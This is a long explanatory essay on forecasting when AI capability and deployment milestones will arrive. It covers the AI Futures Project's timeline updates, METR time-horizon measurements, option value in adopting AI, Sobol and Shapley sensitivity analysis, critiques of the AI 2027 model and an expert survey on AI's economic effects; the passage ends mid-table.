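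Suppose someone with this view gives AGI a 45% chance of arriving in 2027–2030, a 10% chance in 2031–2040 and a 45% chance in 2041–2060, spread evenly within each period. The median is the end of 2035, but that is a poor guess of when AGI will arrive, because there is only a 2% chance that it arrives within a year before or after that date.

The median is also very unstable. Moving five percentage points of probability from the last period to the first brings it forward by five years, to the end of 2030, and moving five points the other way pushes it back to the end of 2040. If 2030 ends without AGI, which this forecaster considered slightly more likely than not, the median moves to late 2048.

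According to the post, the two-humped view is somewhat overstated, because the time horizons measured by METR had recently grown about tenfold a year without faster growth in computing power. Progress may therefore depend less on the scale-up than people thought, which would make dates between the humps somewhat more likely. But for individual deployments, a single yes-or-no prerequisite can easily produce two humps. For example, if a court will either uphold a permit rule or strike it down, a forecaster expects different dates under each ruling. If the case is close, the median may fall in a year that is unlikely under either ruling.

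### The AI Futures Project's updates

Kokotajlo and the other forecasters behind *AI 2027* revise their forecasts every few months and publish their reasons, so their record shows how news moves a median. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a capability milestone rather than a deployment milestone, because a company can reach it without laying anyone off, getting a permit or finding an outside customer.

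Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 after he changed two inputs. He cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one. He also shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

A plain exponential trend gives a rough idea of how much each change contributed. Start from Claude Opus 4.6, which had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes in February 2026, and count a working year as 2,000 hours. The waits from then, in months, are:

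| Doubling time | Three-year horizon required | One-year horizon required |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 68 | 59 |
| 4 months | 49 | 43 |

Together, the two changes move the date 25 months earlier. The lower requirement accounts for 6 to 9 months and the faster doubling for 16 to 19, depending on which change is applied first. In the project's full model, growth speeds up as AI helps with research, so the dates are earlier and the total shift is smaller, about a year and a half.

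Eli Lifland, another member of the project, shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5. The update reports no change to his required horizon, yet his median moved by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid-2030. This also suggests that the faster trend mattered more than the lower requirement. But the comparison is imperfect, because the two men differ on other inputs, and both forecasts also reflect a new version of METR's test and results from three new models.

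One of those models, Opus 4.6, affected both of Kokotajlo's inputs. It extended the fast trend, and it impressed him enough that he lowered the required horizon. If later tests had shown that Opus 4.6 was worse than it first seemed, he would have had to reconsider both inputs.

The August update was closer to the third kind of news, in which the centre hardly moves and the forecaster becomes surer of it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding, and the other extrapolates AI companies' revenue. They reported that their dates had become only slightly earlier but that they felt more confident. Their forecasts were:

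| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts are five months apart at the 10th percentile and 40 years apart at the 90th. They disagree mostly about how badly progress could stall, so news that the technology is on schedule would do little to resolve their disagreement.

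Kokotajlo became more confident because the two new methods and the old one gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because the same person chose the inputs for each method and all three feed into the same larger model. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views. Halstead instead widened his forecast. His model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030, but he thought this was too confident and reduced it to 60%.

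A reader of the update raised a more basic objection, that the speed-up AI gives programmers, however large, doesn't show how AI would do without them. A forecaster would therefore also need evidence of AI working alone. In its simplest model, the project assumes that the milestone corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. That figure is a judgement, and even very good measurements of today's speed-up wouldn't test it.

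### A surprising measurement in November

Larger news came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how fast the company's AI was improving. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the increase to AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7.

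Their new forecast is for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which arrives when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's model simulates many possible futures with different settings. To account for the new estimate, the group kept only the futures in which AI is speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median arrival date in those futures was February 2027.

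They then added a second condition, that the speed-up had been 1.2 times in May, which made the forecast later. Most of the futures that reached 1.7 by November had been accelerating even faster than a rise from 1.2 would imply, and the second condition removed many of them. Both measurements show AI speeding up research, but once the November one is known, the May one makes an early date less likely.

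There is a problem with filtering on so unexpected a result. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. The February date therefore comes from a small and unusual minority of the simulated futures, and it treats an uncertain estimate as exact. Suppose a report like METR's would appear 80% of the time if the speed-up were really that large, and 10% of the time if it were smaller. (These two figures are invented.) Someone who fully trusted the old 4% would then give the large speed-up only a 25% chance:

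0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%.

The group recognises that the surprise is also a good reason to distrust the old model. That is a reason to put less trust in the futures the model picks out. Outsiders can't easily judge how strong the measurement is, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Lifland and colleagues also used simpler methods alongside the filter. A simpler extrapolation of AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and other simple methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Overall, they think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive sometime in 2027, which seems more defensible than February.

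The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also complains that forecasters should have updated months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration and a report from inside Anthropic was bound to reflect it. His criticism relies on the martingale property. If forecasters could tell what the report was likely to show, their forecasts should already have included most of it, and they should have updated in November only on the unexpected part.

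### Adding the chance of a deliberate slowdown

These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government intervention to slow it. Lifland and colleagues adopted this condition in their August update, and they consider such forecasts more informative than guessing the odds of various slowdowns. Before then, the group's published material implied an allowance for such delays, while some members explicitly assumed there would be none, so comparisons with its older forecasts need some care.

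The possibility is hard to dismiss. In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, but that President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with it.

The weighted average used for the Teamsters' lawsuit also turns these forecasts into all-things-considered ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that companies or governments slow development substantially before the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives. The rest of the numbers are also invented:

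| By the end of | If nobody slows development | If somebody does | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60% | 10% | 45% |
| 2028 | 80% | 25% | 64% |
| 2030 | 90% | 60% | 81% |

The median moves from 2027 to the spring of 2028. With these numbers, it falls after the end of 2027 whenever the chance of a slowdown is above 20%.

The calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether the technology is advancing quickly or slowly. But rapid progress might frighten people into acting. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 40% in the futures that would otherwise produce the system in 2027 and 15% in the rest. The overall chance of a slowdown is still 30%. If a slowdown leaves a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, the total chance of arrival by then falls from 45% to 39%. On the other hand, if the system is only a few months away, people may have little time to agree on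 a slowdown, let alone enforce one.

### When the company itself is unsure

A company may delay launching a system because it is unsure how reliable the system is, whereas a forecaster's uncertainty about the launch doesn't delay it. Two companies with the same average estimate of a system's reliability may therefore launch at different times because one is less sure of its estimate.

Take the earlier case of an agent whose successes are worth $100 each and whose failures cost $9,900 each, so that it must succeed 99% of the time to be worth using. Two companies can each sign a two-year contract that they can't cancel. The first knows that the agent succeeds 99.1% of the time, so it expects to gain $10 per task and signs. The second thinks the rate is equally likely to be 98.5% or 99.7%. These rates average 99.1%, so it also expects to gain $10 per task, but the agent would lose $50 per task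 at the lower rate and gain $70 at the higher one.

The first company deploys today, but the second does better to run a six-month pilot first. If it checks 1,000 tasks, it should see about 15 failures at the lower success rate and about three at the higher, which is usually enough to tell them apart. It can then deploy the agent for the remaining 18 months if the success rate is the higher one, and never deploy it otherwise. For each task it has per month, the company would gain an average of $240 by starting at once and $630 by testing first, before subtracting the cost of the pilot.

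Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value". It depends on the commitment being hard to reverse. If the second company could cancel at short notice, it might start straight away and use the live work as its test.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies this reasoning to companies adopting AI. In the model, a company can deploy now, run a pilot or wait. A year later, it learns how good the best available AI has become and, if it hasn't yet deployed, can decide whether to do so. The value of using AI for a year is the company's ability to use it, k, multiplied by the quality of the AI, m. Deployment has a one-off cost that the company can't recover. A company that deploys now gets only part of the later improvement in AI, because it has built its systems around today's models.

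Tewari's illustrative numbers set k at 0.8, today's m at 1, the cost of deployment at 2 and the value of next year's gains at 95% of this year's. Deploying now raises k to 1.0 for next year, through experience. A pilot costs 0.12 and raises k to 1.2. Suppose next year's AI will have an average quality of 1.8 and that a company deploying now would capture 80% of the improvement. Its expected gain is then

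0.8 × 1 − 2 + 0.95 × 1.0 × (1 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.358.

If quality is equally likely to be 1.0 or 2.6, the average is still 1.8 and this gain stays the same. A company that ran a pilot would deploy only if quality reached 2.6, so its expected gain is

0.95 × ½ × (1.2 × 2.6 − 2) − 0.12 = 0.412.

| Quality of next year's AI | Deploy now | Pilot first | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 for certain | 0.358 | 0.032 | 0 |
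| 1.0 or 2.6, equally likely | 0.358 | 0.412 | 0.038 |

Uncertainty alone can change the best choice from deploying now to running a pilot, but only if the spread is wide. Over the narrower range that Tewari plots, deploying now remains the best choice for a company that captures most of the improvement, though its advantage shrinks as the spread widens.

A second version of the model lets the quality of AI vary continuously and calculates how valuable a deployment must look before a company commits. With Tewari's values for growth and interest, the deployment has to be worth about 1.9 times its cost if annual volatility is 20%, and about 2.9 times if it is 40%. A higher threshold usually means a later start, although a more volatile technology also has a better chance of reaching it early.

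Faster progress can have a similar effect. If the company would capture only 20% of later improvements, raising the expected quality of next year's AI from 1.8 to 2.4 changes the value of immediate deployment from a loss of 0.098 to a gain of 0.016. But the value of a pilot rises more, from 0.117 to 0.726, so the company has even more reason to hold off on full deployment. Faster progress could bring a capability milestone forward while delaying full deployment at some companies.

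The model shows that such delays can be rational, but not how common they are. Its numbers are illustrative, and it leaves out competitors, who may take the customers of a company that waits. (Tewari works for an investment firm that focuses on AI.) The paper cites a finding by Gandhi and colleagues that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after a popular AI assistant came out in late 2022. Gandhi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of waiting, but other explanations are possible, such as managers expecting AI to reduce their need for equipment.

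The effect of news about a prerequisite depends on who receives it. If an insurer privately shows a forecaster that a truck is safe, the forecast should change but the launch date won't. If the insurer publishes the same evidence, hesitant freight companies may sign contracts sooner, which could make the launch happen earlier.

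## Calculating each prerequisite's share of the uncertainty

A forecaster with limited time may have to choose between studying AI progress and studying regulators. The better choice depends partly on how much each contributes to the uncertainty about the deployment date. A forecaster with an explicit model, meaning a formula or simulation that turns a set of inputs into a date, can calculate these contributions. Without one, they have to estimate them from surveys of experts.

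### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to set every input to its central value, change one, and record how far the date moves. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update contains a model small enough to test this way by hand. It uses how much AI speeds up programmers to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. A speed-up of 1 means AI gives no help, so the model subtracts 1 from the speed-up and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady pace until the speed-up reaches the required level. Kokotajlo's central values are a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. The remainder must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

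The alternative values below also come from the update. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly a lower bound for the current speed-up, and 4 is the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff. The shorter doubling time is based on such surveys, and the higher requirement is the median in the project's full model.

| Input changed | New value | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 21 |
| Present speed-up | 1.04 | 44 |
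| Present speed-up | 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 15 |
| Required speed-up | 32 | 25 |

Varying the present speed-up moves the date by 31 months, far more than varying either of the other two inputs. But much of that swing comes from using 1.04 as the low value, which is the low end of a METR study whose high end was 1.2. Using 1.2 instead would shrink the swing to about 20 months. How important an input looks therefore depends partly on how wide a range the analyst gives it.

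One precaution is to repeat the analysis with different ranges for the inputs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* does this for an older forecasting model, the Full Takeoff Model. It presents 10,000 simulated futures, then a second set with a more aggressive range for the computing power needed to automate all productive work. It also ranks the inputs by importance, though Epoch AI calls this analysis "superficial".

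Changing one input at a time can also miss an effect completely. Suppose a driverless freight service needs a capable truck and an accepted safety record. The capability arrives in year 2 or year 6, the record in year 3 or year 11, each at even odds, and the two are independent. If both arrive at their central values, years 4 and 7, the service launches in year 7. Moving only the capability to year 2 or year 6 doesn't change the launch date, so the capability's timing appears not to matter. Yet if the record arrives in year 3, a late capability delays the launch by three years, from year 3 to year 6.

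### Letting the other inputs vary

A better method fixes one input at each of its possible values while the others vary as usual. The freight service has four equally likely launch dates:

| | Record in year 3 | Record in year 11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability in year 2 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Capability in year 6 | 6 | 11 | 8.5 |
| **Average** | 4.5 | 11 | 7.75 |

If the forecaster learns when the capability will arrive, the average launch date becomes 7 or 8.5, and the possible dates are still five or eight years apart. If they learn when the record will be accepted, the average becomes 4.5 or 11, and the possible dates are at most three years apart.

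The mathematician Ilya Sobol's method turns these averages into shares of the variance:

1. The four launch dates have a variance of (4.75² + 3.25² + 1.75² + 3.25²)/4 = 11.69.
2. The averages for the two capability dates, 7 and 8.5, are each 0.75 from the overall average. Their variance is 0.75² = 0.56, which is 5% of 11.69.
3. The averages for the two record dates, 4.5 and 11, are each 3.25 from the overall average. Their variance is 3.25² = 10.56, or 90%.
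4. The remaining 0.56, or 5%, comes from the interaction between the two, because a late capability delays the launch only if the record is early.

The 5% and 90% are first-order shares. For a launch date T and an input X, the first-order share is

Var(E[T | X]) / Var(T).

By the law of total variance, this is the fraction of the variance that a forecaster can expect to remove by learning X alone. The total share also counts the interactions that involve X. It is the fraction that would remain, on average, after the forecaster had learned everything except X:

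E[Var(T | all other inputs)] / Var(T).

The total shares are 10% for the capability and 95% for the record. They add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

Suppose the late date for the capability is year 20 instead of year 6. The possible launch dates become 3, 11, 20 and 20, and the first-order shares become 84% for the capability and 8% for the record. The forecaster's view of the record hasn't changed, but the record's share has fallen from 90% to 8%. This is because the capability now causes much larger differences in the launch date, and because the date of the record has no effect on the launch date when the capability is late.

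For a larger model, a computer fixes X at one value, runs thousands of simulations with the other inputs drawn at random, and records the average date. It repeats this for other values of X and calculates the variance of the averages. Listing every interaction is rarely practical, since 33 inputs can form about 8.6 billion groups. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) explains that analysts therefore usually calculate only the first-order and total shares, which are enough in practice.

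### Sharing the credit between linked prerequisites

Sobol's shares are harder to interpret when the inputs are correlated. In the original example, suppose the record is early 80% of the time when the capability is early, and late 80% of the time when the capability is late. The first-order shares become 51% for the capability and 95% for the record, which add up to 146%. The capability's share has risen tenfold because its date is now a good predictor of the record's date.

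Shapley effects solve the adding-up problem by borrowing a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The analyst considers every order in which a forecaster could learn the inputs and averages how much variance each input removes:

| | Removed if learned first | Removed if learned second | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 51% | 5% | 28% |
| Record | 95% | 49% | 72% |

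Shapley effects always add up to 100%. When inputs are independent, each one gets its own first-order share plus an equal part of every interaction it is involved in, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) illustrates. In the original example, the capability would get 7% and the record 93%. The calculation takes a lot of simulation, but *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss, 2017) shows that analysts can still estimate the effects precisely by replacing a slow model with a fast statistical approximation.

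A prerequisite can have a large Shapley effect without delaying the launch. Suppose the capability arrives in year 1 or 2 instead of year 2 or 6, with the same 80% link. The record then always comes last and sets the launch date by itself, but the capability still gets an 18% share. That share is reasonable for someone deciding what to study, since news about the capability helps predict the record. It would mislead someone deciding what to speed up, because getting the capability sooner wouldn't bring the launch forward.

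### When a decision depends on the date

A company that has to act on a forecast may care about only one part of the distribution. The expected value of partial perfect information measures how much the company would gain, on average, from learning one input exactly before it decides. ("Partial" means that it still doesn't know the others.) In symbols, where d is the decision,

E[max over d of E(payoff | X, d)] − max over d of E(payoff | d).

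Suppose a company can lease a depot that earns it $10 million if the freight service launches by the end of year 4 and loses $2 million otherwise. In the original example, the service launches by then only if the capability and the record both come early. Their dates are independent, so the chance of this is 25%. Leasing is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2 = $1 million on average, so the company should sign.

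If it first learned that the capability would be late, it would turn down the lease and lose nothing. If it learned that the capability would be early, the chance of a timely launch would rise to 50% and the lease would be worth $4 million. The average of these two outcomes is $2 million, so learning the capability's date is worth $1 million. By the same arithmetic, learning the record's date is also worth $1 million, although the record accounts for 90% of the variance and the capability for 5%.

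The values change with the deadline. If the depot paid off for any launch by the end of year 7, learning about the record would still be worth $1 million, but learning about the capability would be worth nothing, because the launch would meet that deadline if the record was early, regardless of what happened to the capability.

### Far-off dates, "never" and certain delays

Variance depends on squared distances, so a remote possibility can dominate it. Suppose the capability arrives in year 2 or year 12 at even odds. The record has a 98% chance of arriving in year 1 and a 2% chance of arriving in year 102. Most people would say that the launch date depends mainly on the capability, but the variance points to the record:

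| What the shares divide up | Capability | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the launch date | 12% | 88% |
| Variance of the logarithm of the launch date | 80% | 19% |
| Variance of "launched by year 10" (1 if yes, 0 if no) | 96% | 2% |

Taking logarithms makes the analysis depend on ratios, so the gap between years 2 and 4 counts as much as the gap between years 20 and 40. The last row depends only on whether the service has launched by a given date, so a launch after that date counts the same whether it comes in year 12 or year 102.

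Only the last method works when the launch might never happen. The variance of the launch date is then undefined, with or without logarithms, but the forecaster can still count "never" as a "no" when asking whether the service launches by a given date. However, the shares depend on the date chosen. In the original example, the capability and the record each account for a third of the variance in whether the service launches by year 4, and their interaction accounts for the last third. For year 7, the record accounts for all of the variance. A forecaster should therefore calculate the shares for several dates.

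A prerequisite can also greatly delay a launch and still have no share of the uncertainty. Suppose a law is certain to ban driverless trucks until year 10. The four launch dates in the original example become 10, 11, 10 and 11. The ban delays the launch by an average of two and three-quarter years, more than changing any other single date in the example would likely save, but its share is zero because its end date is certain. All the remaining variance comes from the record, and an early record would bring the launch forward by only one year. A company choosing where to lobby needs to know what would happen if the ban were lifted, and the shares don't measure that.

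### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced the simulation behind the forecasts that Kokotajlo and Lifland have since revised several times. The simulation extrapolated METR's time horizons to the level an Automated Coder would need, while allowing for changes in computing power, staff and how much AI helps its own developers.

The project's sensitivity analysis identified one input as especially important for that date: how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. If doublings keep getting easier, the horizon grows faster than exponentially. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing this input alone can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

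Kokotajlo got a smaller swing of five years. With his other inputs fixed, switching to steady exponential growth moved the date from 2029 to 2034. The 2049 date also assumes steady exponential growth, so most of the 15-year gap between 2034 and 2049 must come from the other inputs. An input's swing can therefore be very misleading if the analyst doesn't also list the values of the other inputs.

Kokotajlo then changed a second input. With steady exponential growth and a doubling time of about four months, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030, only a year later than in his original forecast. He also doubted whether he should hold the required time horizon fixed, because someone who expects steady growth probably interprets long horizons differently. His inputs were linked, which a table of separate changes can't reflect. The project's simulations include correlations between the inputs for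 coding and those for research judgement, so Shapley effects would suit the model better than Sobol's shares.

The disagreement about acceleration is one reason the AI Futures Project now gives most weight to programmers' speed-up. Forecasters are less uncertain about the speed-up an Automated Coder would provide than about its time horizon, and the forecast date depends less on whether growth accelerates.

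### A model with eight inputs

Kwa built his own model partly to avoid this sensitivity. It has 8 inputs where the AI Futures Model has 33, and it leaves out time horizons. Instead it forecasts f, the fraction of AI research and development that AI can automate, from computing power C and software efficiency S:

f = 1/(1 + e^(−v(ln(CS) − ln E))).

E is the level of CS at which AI can automate half the work, and v determines how quickly automation increases as AI improves. As f rises, human researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks, which makes S grow faster. The median date for 99% automation is 2032.

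To test the model, Kwa fixed each input at a series of values, drew the others at random, and plotted the median date. Only v and β, an exponent for how quickly software improvements get harder to find, made a large difference. With β at 0.9, near the top of its range of 0.3 to 1, the median is still 2034.

A rough calculation shows why v matters so much. The fraction f follows an S-shaped curve, so getting from f₀ to 99% requires ln(CS) to rise by

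(1/v) × [ln(0.99/0.01) − ln(f₀/(1 − f₀))].

In January 2026, according to Kwa's assumptions, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so ln(CS) was rising by about 2.6 a year. Holding that pace constant gives these waits, in years:

| Input varied | Favourable end | Unfavourable end |
|---|---|---|
| 1/v, from 1.5 to 4.2 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| Fraction already automated, from 50% to 25% | 5.1 | 6.3 |

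Varying 1/v across its range changes the date by more than five years, and varying the fraction already automated changes it by about one year. The dates are rough because the calculation ignores both the boost from automation and the slower growth in computing power that Kwa assumes after 2029.

Kwa considers it likely that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That conclusion depends on the S-shaped curve as well as the eight inputs, and Kwa notes that the curve probably can't be tested on past data because AI automated so little research before 2025. He spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on its exact dates.

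### Uncertainty in the measurements

Forecasts based on time horizons also inherit any errors in METR's measurements. In March 2026, METR compared the sources of error and concluded that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of statistical method. At a four-month doubling time, its estimates for recent models' 50% horizons convert into these changes in the date when AI reaches a given horizon:

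| Source of error | Effect on the measured horizon | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite contains | often a factor of 2 either way | 4 months either way |
| Shape of the fitted curve | up to 35% lower | up to 2½ months later |
| Dropping the public tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 3 months later |
| Errors in the human times | perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | perhaps 2 months later, at most 5 |

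The third row is another example of the effect of task choice. Removing the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because it had scored highly on only five of the suite's tasks, all in research engineering.

These effects are small compared with a swing from 2028 to 2049, because an error that affects every model equally shifts the date by a fixed number of months. An error that affects only the newest models is worse, because it also distorts the growth rate. Suppose measured horizons grow eightfold in a year, which means a doubling time of four months. If the newest model's true horizon is 40% below the measured one, real growth was only 4.8-fold and the doubling time is 5.3 months. The forecast date for a capability that requires ten more doublings then moves from 40 months away to 53. Several of the errors METR lists affect the most capable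 models most, because those models are closest to the limit of what the suite can measure.

### Doubt about the model itself

All of these methods vary the inputs without testing the model itself. The dispute over the original *AI 2027* model shows how much that can miss. That model predicted when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineers can, much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal published a long critique of it.

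One curve titotal criticized was the faster-than-exponential one, in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together add up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite within four years, even if it starts at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes.

The choice of curve also affects which inputs seem important. Take a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a requirement of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, and leave out any help from AI. The waits, in months, are:

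| Starting horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Steady doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 37 | 73 |
| 3.75 minutes | 38 | 82 |

An analyst using the accelerating curve would conclude that the starting horizon hardly matters, but that conclusion comes from the formula, not from anything known about AI. With the steady curve, a fourfold error in the starting horizon shifts the forecast by nine months.

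Past data can't show which curve is right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable inputs, to METR's time horizon measurements. Both curves matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a few months.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data but defended giving substantial weight to acceleration. Its main argument is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. If one accepts that definition of a time horizon, this is a reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it doesn't show that acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right rate.

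The project also acknowledged several mistakes. A bug in how the code estimated AI's help with research had made the median about nine months too early. Correcting this and the other problems found by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median for Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Varying the inputs would not have corrected the forecast, because every simulation ran on the same faulty code.

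The next version of the model moved the date even further, from January 2027 to December 2031 with every input at its median value, according to AI Futures Project. About one of those five years came from revised estimates of inputs such as the doubling time, and another from slower projected growth in computing power and staff. The other three came from changes to how the model works, chiefly a smaller boost from AI before the milestone and an allowance for the computing power that experiments need.

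A forecaster can include some of this doubt by treating the choice of model as another input. Suppose the forecaster gives even odds to two models, one that predicts 2029 on average and one that predicts 2034, each with a standard deviation of two years. (The odds and the standard deviation are invented.) The variance between the models is 2.5² = 6.25 and the variance within each is 2² = 4. The choice of model therefore accounts for 61% of the total variance, but a forecaster who used only one of the models would calculate that share as zero.

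This covers only the models someone has thought of, so Lifland also adjusts the result by judgement. In December 2025 he moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown flaws and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model and thinks it improved that forecast. That is only one success, but the size of the later corrections suggests he was right to widen his range.

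The reply also responded to titotal's view that nobody should base life decisions on models this poorly supported. It argued that people have to act on some view of when advanced AI will arrive, even if only when choosing whether to go to law school, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That seems fair, as long as they don't mistake the spread of the simulation results for all of the uncertainty.

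### Prerequisites that the models leave out

Neither the AI Futures Model nor Kwa's model has inputs for permits, reliability records that regulators will accept, insurers or liability rules. They don't need these inputs because they forecast capability milestones. The AI Futures Project's revenue method comes closest to forecasting deployment, since revenue depends on customers being willing to pay. But it can't separate the effect of better AI on revenue from that of lower prices or easier approval. The project's dates also don't account for deliberate slowdowns.

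Anyone who uses such a model to forecast a deployment has to add the missing steps, which changes each prerequisite's share of the variance. Suppose a model gives the date of a capability with a standard deviation of two years. The reliability record, permit and insurance come afterwards, and the time they take together has a standard deviation of three years, independent of the capability date. (Both figures are invented.) The variances, 4 and 9, add to 13. The capability accounts for 4/13, or 31%, of the variance in the deployment date, so a technical input that accounts for half the variance in the capability date would account for only about 15% of the variance in the deployment date.

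## Measuring the shares from expert forecasts

An engineer and an insurer may disagree about when driverless freight will start because they disagree about when the trucks will be capable, or about how soon everyone else will accept them. Their predicted launch dates alone don't show which. If there is no model to analyse, a forecaster can ask each of them for the probability that the trucks will be capable by the end of 2030, and the probability that the service will launch by then if the trucks are capable.

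Suppose the engineer answers 90% and 50%, which makes the overall chance of a launch 45%, and the insurer answers 80% and 20%, which makes it 16%. If the insurer adopted the engineer's view of the trucks, the 16% would rise only to 18%. If the insurer adopted the engineer's view of what happens once the trucks work, it would rise to 40%. Almost all of their disagreement is therefore about prerequisites other than capability.

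### Forecasts under three scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used this approach in a survey of how AI will affect the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and few of the 4,866 experts they contacted took part. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers to correct for this.

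Respondents gave the probability of each of three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
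- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay its use. But an ability counted only if AI could perform the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Their definition of capability therefore includes acceptable cost and a high enough success rate, which a deployment forecaster might list separately. It leaves out permits, insurance, customers' willingness to use AI and the evidence needed to prove reliability.

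Respondents then forecast economic outcomes twice, once overall and once assuming each scenario. The economists' answers were:

| Scenario | Average probability | Middle half of the probabilities | Median annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | Median share of work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 17–60% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 32–65% | 2.6% | 12.9% |
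| Rapid | 14.0% | 7–20% | 3.3% | 24.2% |

Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% probability on average, and the public gave it 18.1%. When the economists did not assume any scenario, their median growth forecast was 2.5%, barely above the recent rate of 2.4%, although they thought moderate or rapid progress more likely than not. In their written reasons, they most often cited slow and uneven adoption, pointing to the decades that electrification, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity.

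### Splitting the variance four ways

To combine the answers, imagine drawing an expert at random, then a scenario using that expert's probabilities, then an outcome from that expert's forecast for the scenario. Let I be the expert, R the scenario and Y the outcome. Applying the law of total variance twice gives

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I]).

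The table covers the four terms in order. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| What the term measures | GDP growth, 2025–2029 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
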